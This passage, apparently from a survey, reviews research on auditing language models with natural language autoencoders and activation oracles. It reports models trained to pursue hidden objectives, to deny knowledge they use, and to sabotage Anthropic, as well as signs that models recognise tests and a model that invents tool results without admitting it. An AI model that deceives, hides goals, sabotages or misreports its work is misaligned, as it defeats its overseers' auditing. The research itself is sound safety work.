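An oracle needs a question, so the auditor has to know what to ask. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) doesn't. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this by

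$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared distance of activations from their mean}}$$

where FVE stands for the fraction of variance explained. Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Because the second model turns text into activations, an auditor can edit a description and test its effect on the target. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot, the NLA's text at the end of the first line contains the word "rabbit", the rhyme the model goes on to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese", then pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction. The new line ended as they intended about half the time, which is some evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

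Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model with the 47 habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The earlier 13% comes from a different agent with different tools, so it isn't comparable with these figures. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found phrases like "known reward model biases" in the NLA's text.

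The NLA helped the agents connect the habits to a cause, which a list of 47 rules leaves out, but it didn't help them find significantly more habits. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later one produced text about individual habits but not about reward models.

### Information that a model holds but does not act on

The warehouse robot drives the same way by day and by night, so neither RER nor a tree trained to imitate the robot can show that its hidden units distinguish the two. Methods that read activations could, but most tests of them concern a slightly different problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information that they deny having. One adapts its answers to a female user but, when asked, denies knowing the user's gender. The user's gender affects the model's answers, so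 a good enough rule list could reveal that the model uses it. In their tests, the most effective techniques used only text. They gave the model the beginning of a reply and let it continue.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a case closer to the robot's. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favorite food. They then gave each model only the sentence "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person. The model's next words need not depend on the person's favorite food. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. A copy of an open model without oracle training was right about 5% of the time when given the same activations. The signal is weak, but rules describing the model's actions on that prompt would not reveal these facts at all.

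Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model cannot report. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, English essays and asked for the writer's native language, using 32 wordings. They asked similar questions about the age of bloggers and when books were written. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. The information may still affect Qwen's output, since the researchers chose facts that could help it predict the next word.

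Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was more accurate using only the text. An auditor could therefore use a strong model to infer facts about the writer from the essay, but this wouldn't show whether Qwen's activations contain the same information.

Audits of Claude models have looked for signs that their activations represent a situation as a test. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations that users had shared for training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic. The rate stayed the same or fell in all 11 cases, though some differences were within the noise. They sampled 50 words or word pieces from each answer and counted the answer if any of them showed such a sign, so the percentages are useful for comparing situations but not as absolute rates.

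A rule states what the policy would do if the input were different, but descriptions of activations seem to contain little about this. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen multiple-choice questions with a mark next to a wrong answer and tried to tell from the NLA's text whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor their improved version of the NLA helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

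Both approaches could miss a dormant trigger. If the robot has never seen the floor marking, its activations on ordinary inputs may contain no trace of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

### Descriptions that come from somewhere else

A fluent description of an activation can be wrong, and its content may not come from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a language model only the original text and the question, without the activations. On six kinds of factual question, Llama was right 64% of the time on average, the same as a version trained to read activations. Another model, Ministral, was right 68% of the time without activations and 61% with them.

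In another experiment, the describing model had knowledge that the target lacked, and its descriptions often reflected that knowledge instead of the target's. An auditor could therefore report that the target has dangerous knowledge when only the describing model does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that even a correct answer can mislead, because the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text and answered from that.

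The NLA that helped find the hidden objective has a related problem. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held information about the invented Oxford paper, and its text could come partly from those weights and not only from the activation. That matters less for finding the objective, since the target learned the same material, but it makes the text weaker evidence about what the target was computing at that moment.

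NLAs also generate made-up details. In the rabbit example, the text mentioned a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that statements about general themes are true more often than specific ones, and that statements are more reliable when they recur at several positions.

The training objective may explain part of this. To rebuild an activation, the second model needs a text that distinguishes it from other activations, and a text can do that even if some of its details are wrong. For example, "An angry customer asks about a late parcel" might identify the right activation even if the customer is calm.

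*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this directly. In 40 conversations, a monitoring model used the NLA's text to choose between a true account of the activation and a false one. When the false account described a different activation, the model chose the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the false account described the same activation but changed one, two or four claims, the model chose the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

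Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in three families of open models, even as the text became more useful for predicting behavior. Chen slowed the increase by modeling the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single one.

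Bazzani and Mossing instead added a short final training stage that rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. This made claims about the input text substantially more accurate. A judge can check those claims by reading the text, but there is no similar way to check a claim that the model was trying to mislead a grader.

### Are planted behaviors typical?

All the success rates above for finding hidden objectives and behaviors come from models that researchers altered on purpose. Behaviors planted this way could be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, while a natural fault might be spread more widely. To make the traces less obvious, Karvonen and colleagues added ordinary conversations to the training data of several target models, where they made up as much as 90% of the total.

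Planted behaviours could also be unusually hard to find, because researchers often train the model not to disclose them. The model may have had no such training for bad behaviours that arose naturally.

In AuditBench, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which kind is more like a natural fault, so an auditor can't use either figure as the chance of finding one.

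*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier case, where models had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of the two normal models. Five models is a small sample, though random guessing with a coin would label all five correctly only one time in 32. Including normal models made the test more realistic than AuditBench in one respect, because the auditor could have raised a false alarm.

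The NLA has also had some success with natural faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's text referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in its original language. This is good evidence that the method can help with a real problem, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many natural faults the same audits missed.

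Bazzani and Mossing tested the NLA on a natural behavior with a known answer. They gave Qwen office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. They then checked the NLA's text for phrases such as "mock license records". The text sometimes revealed that the result was made up, but the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.
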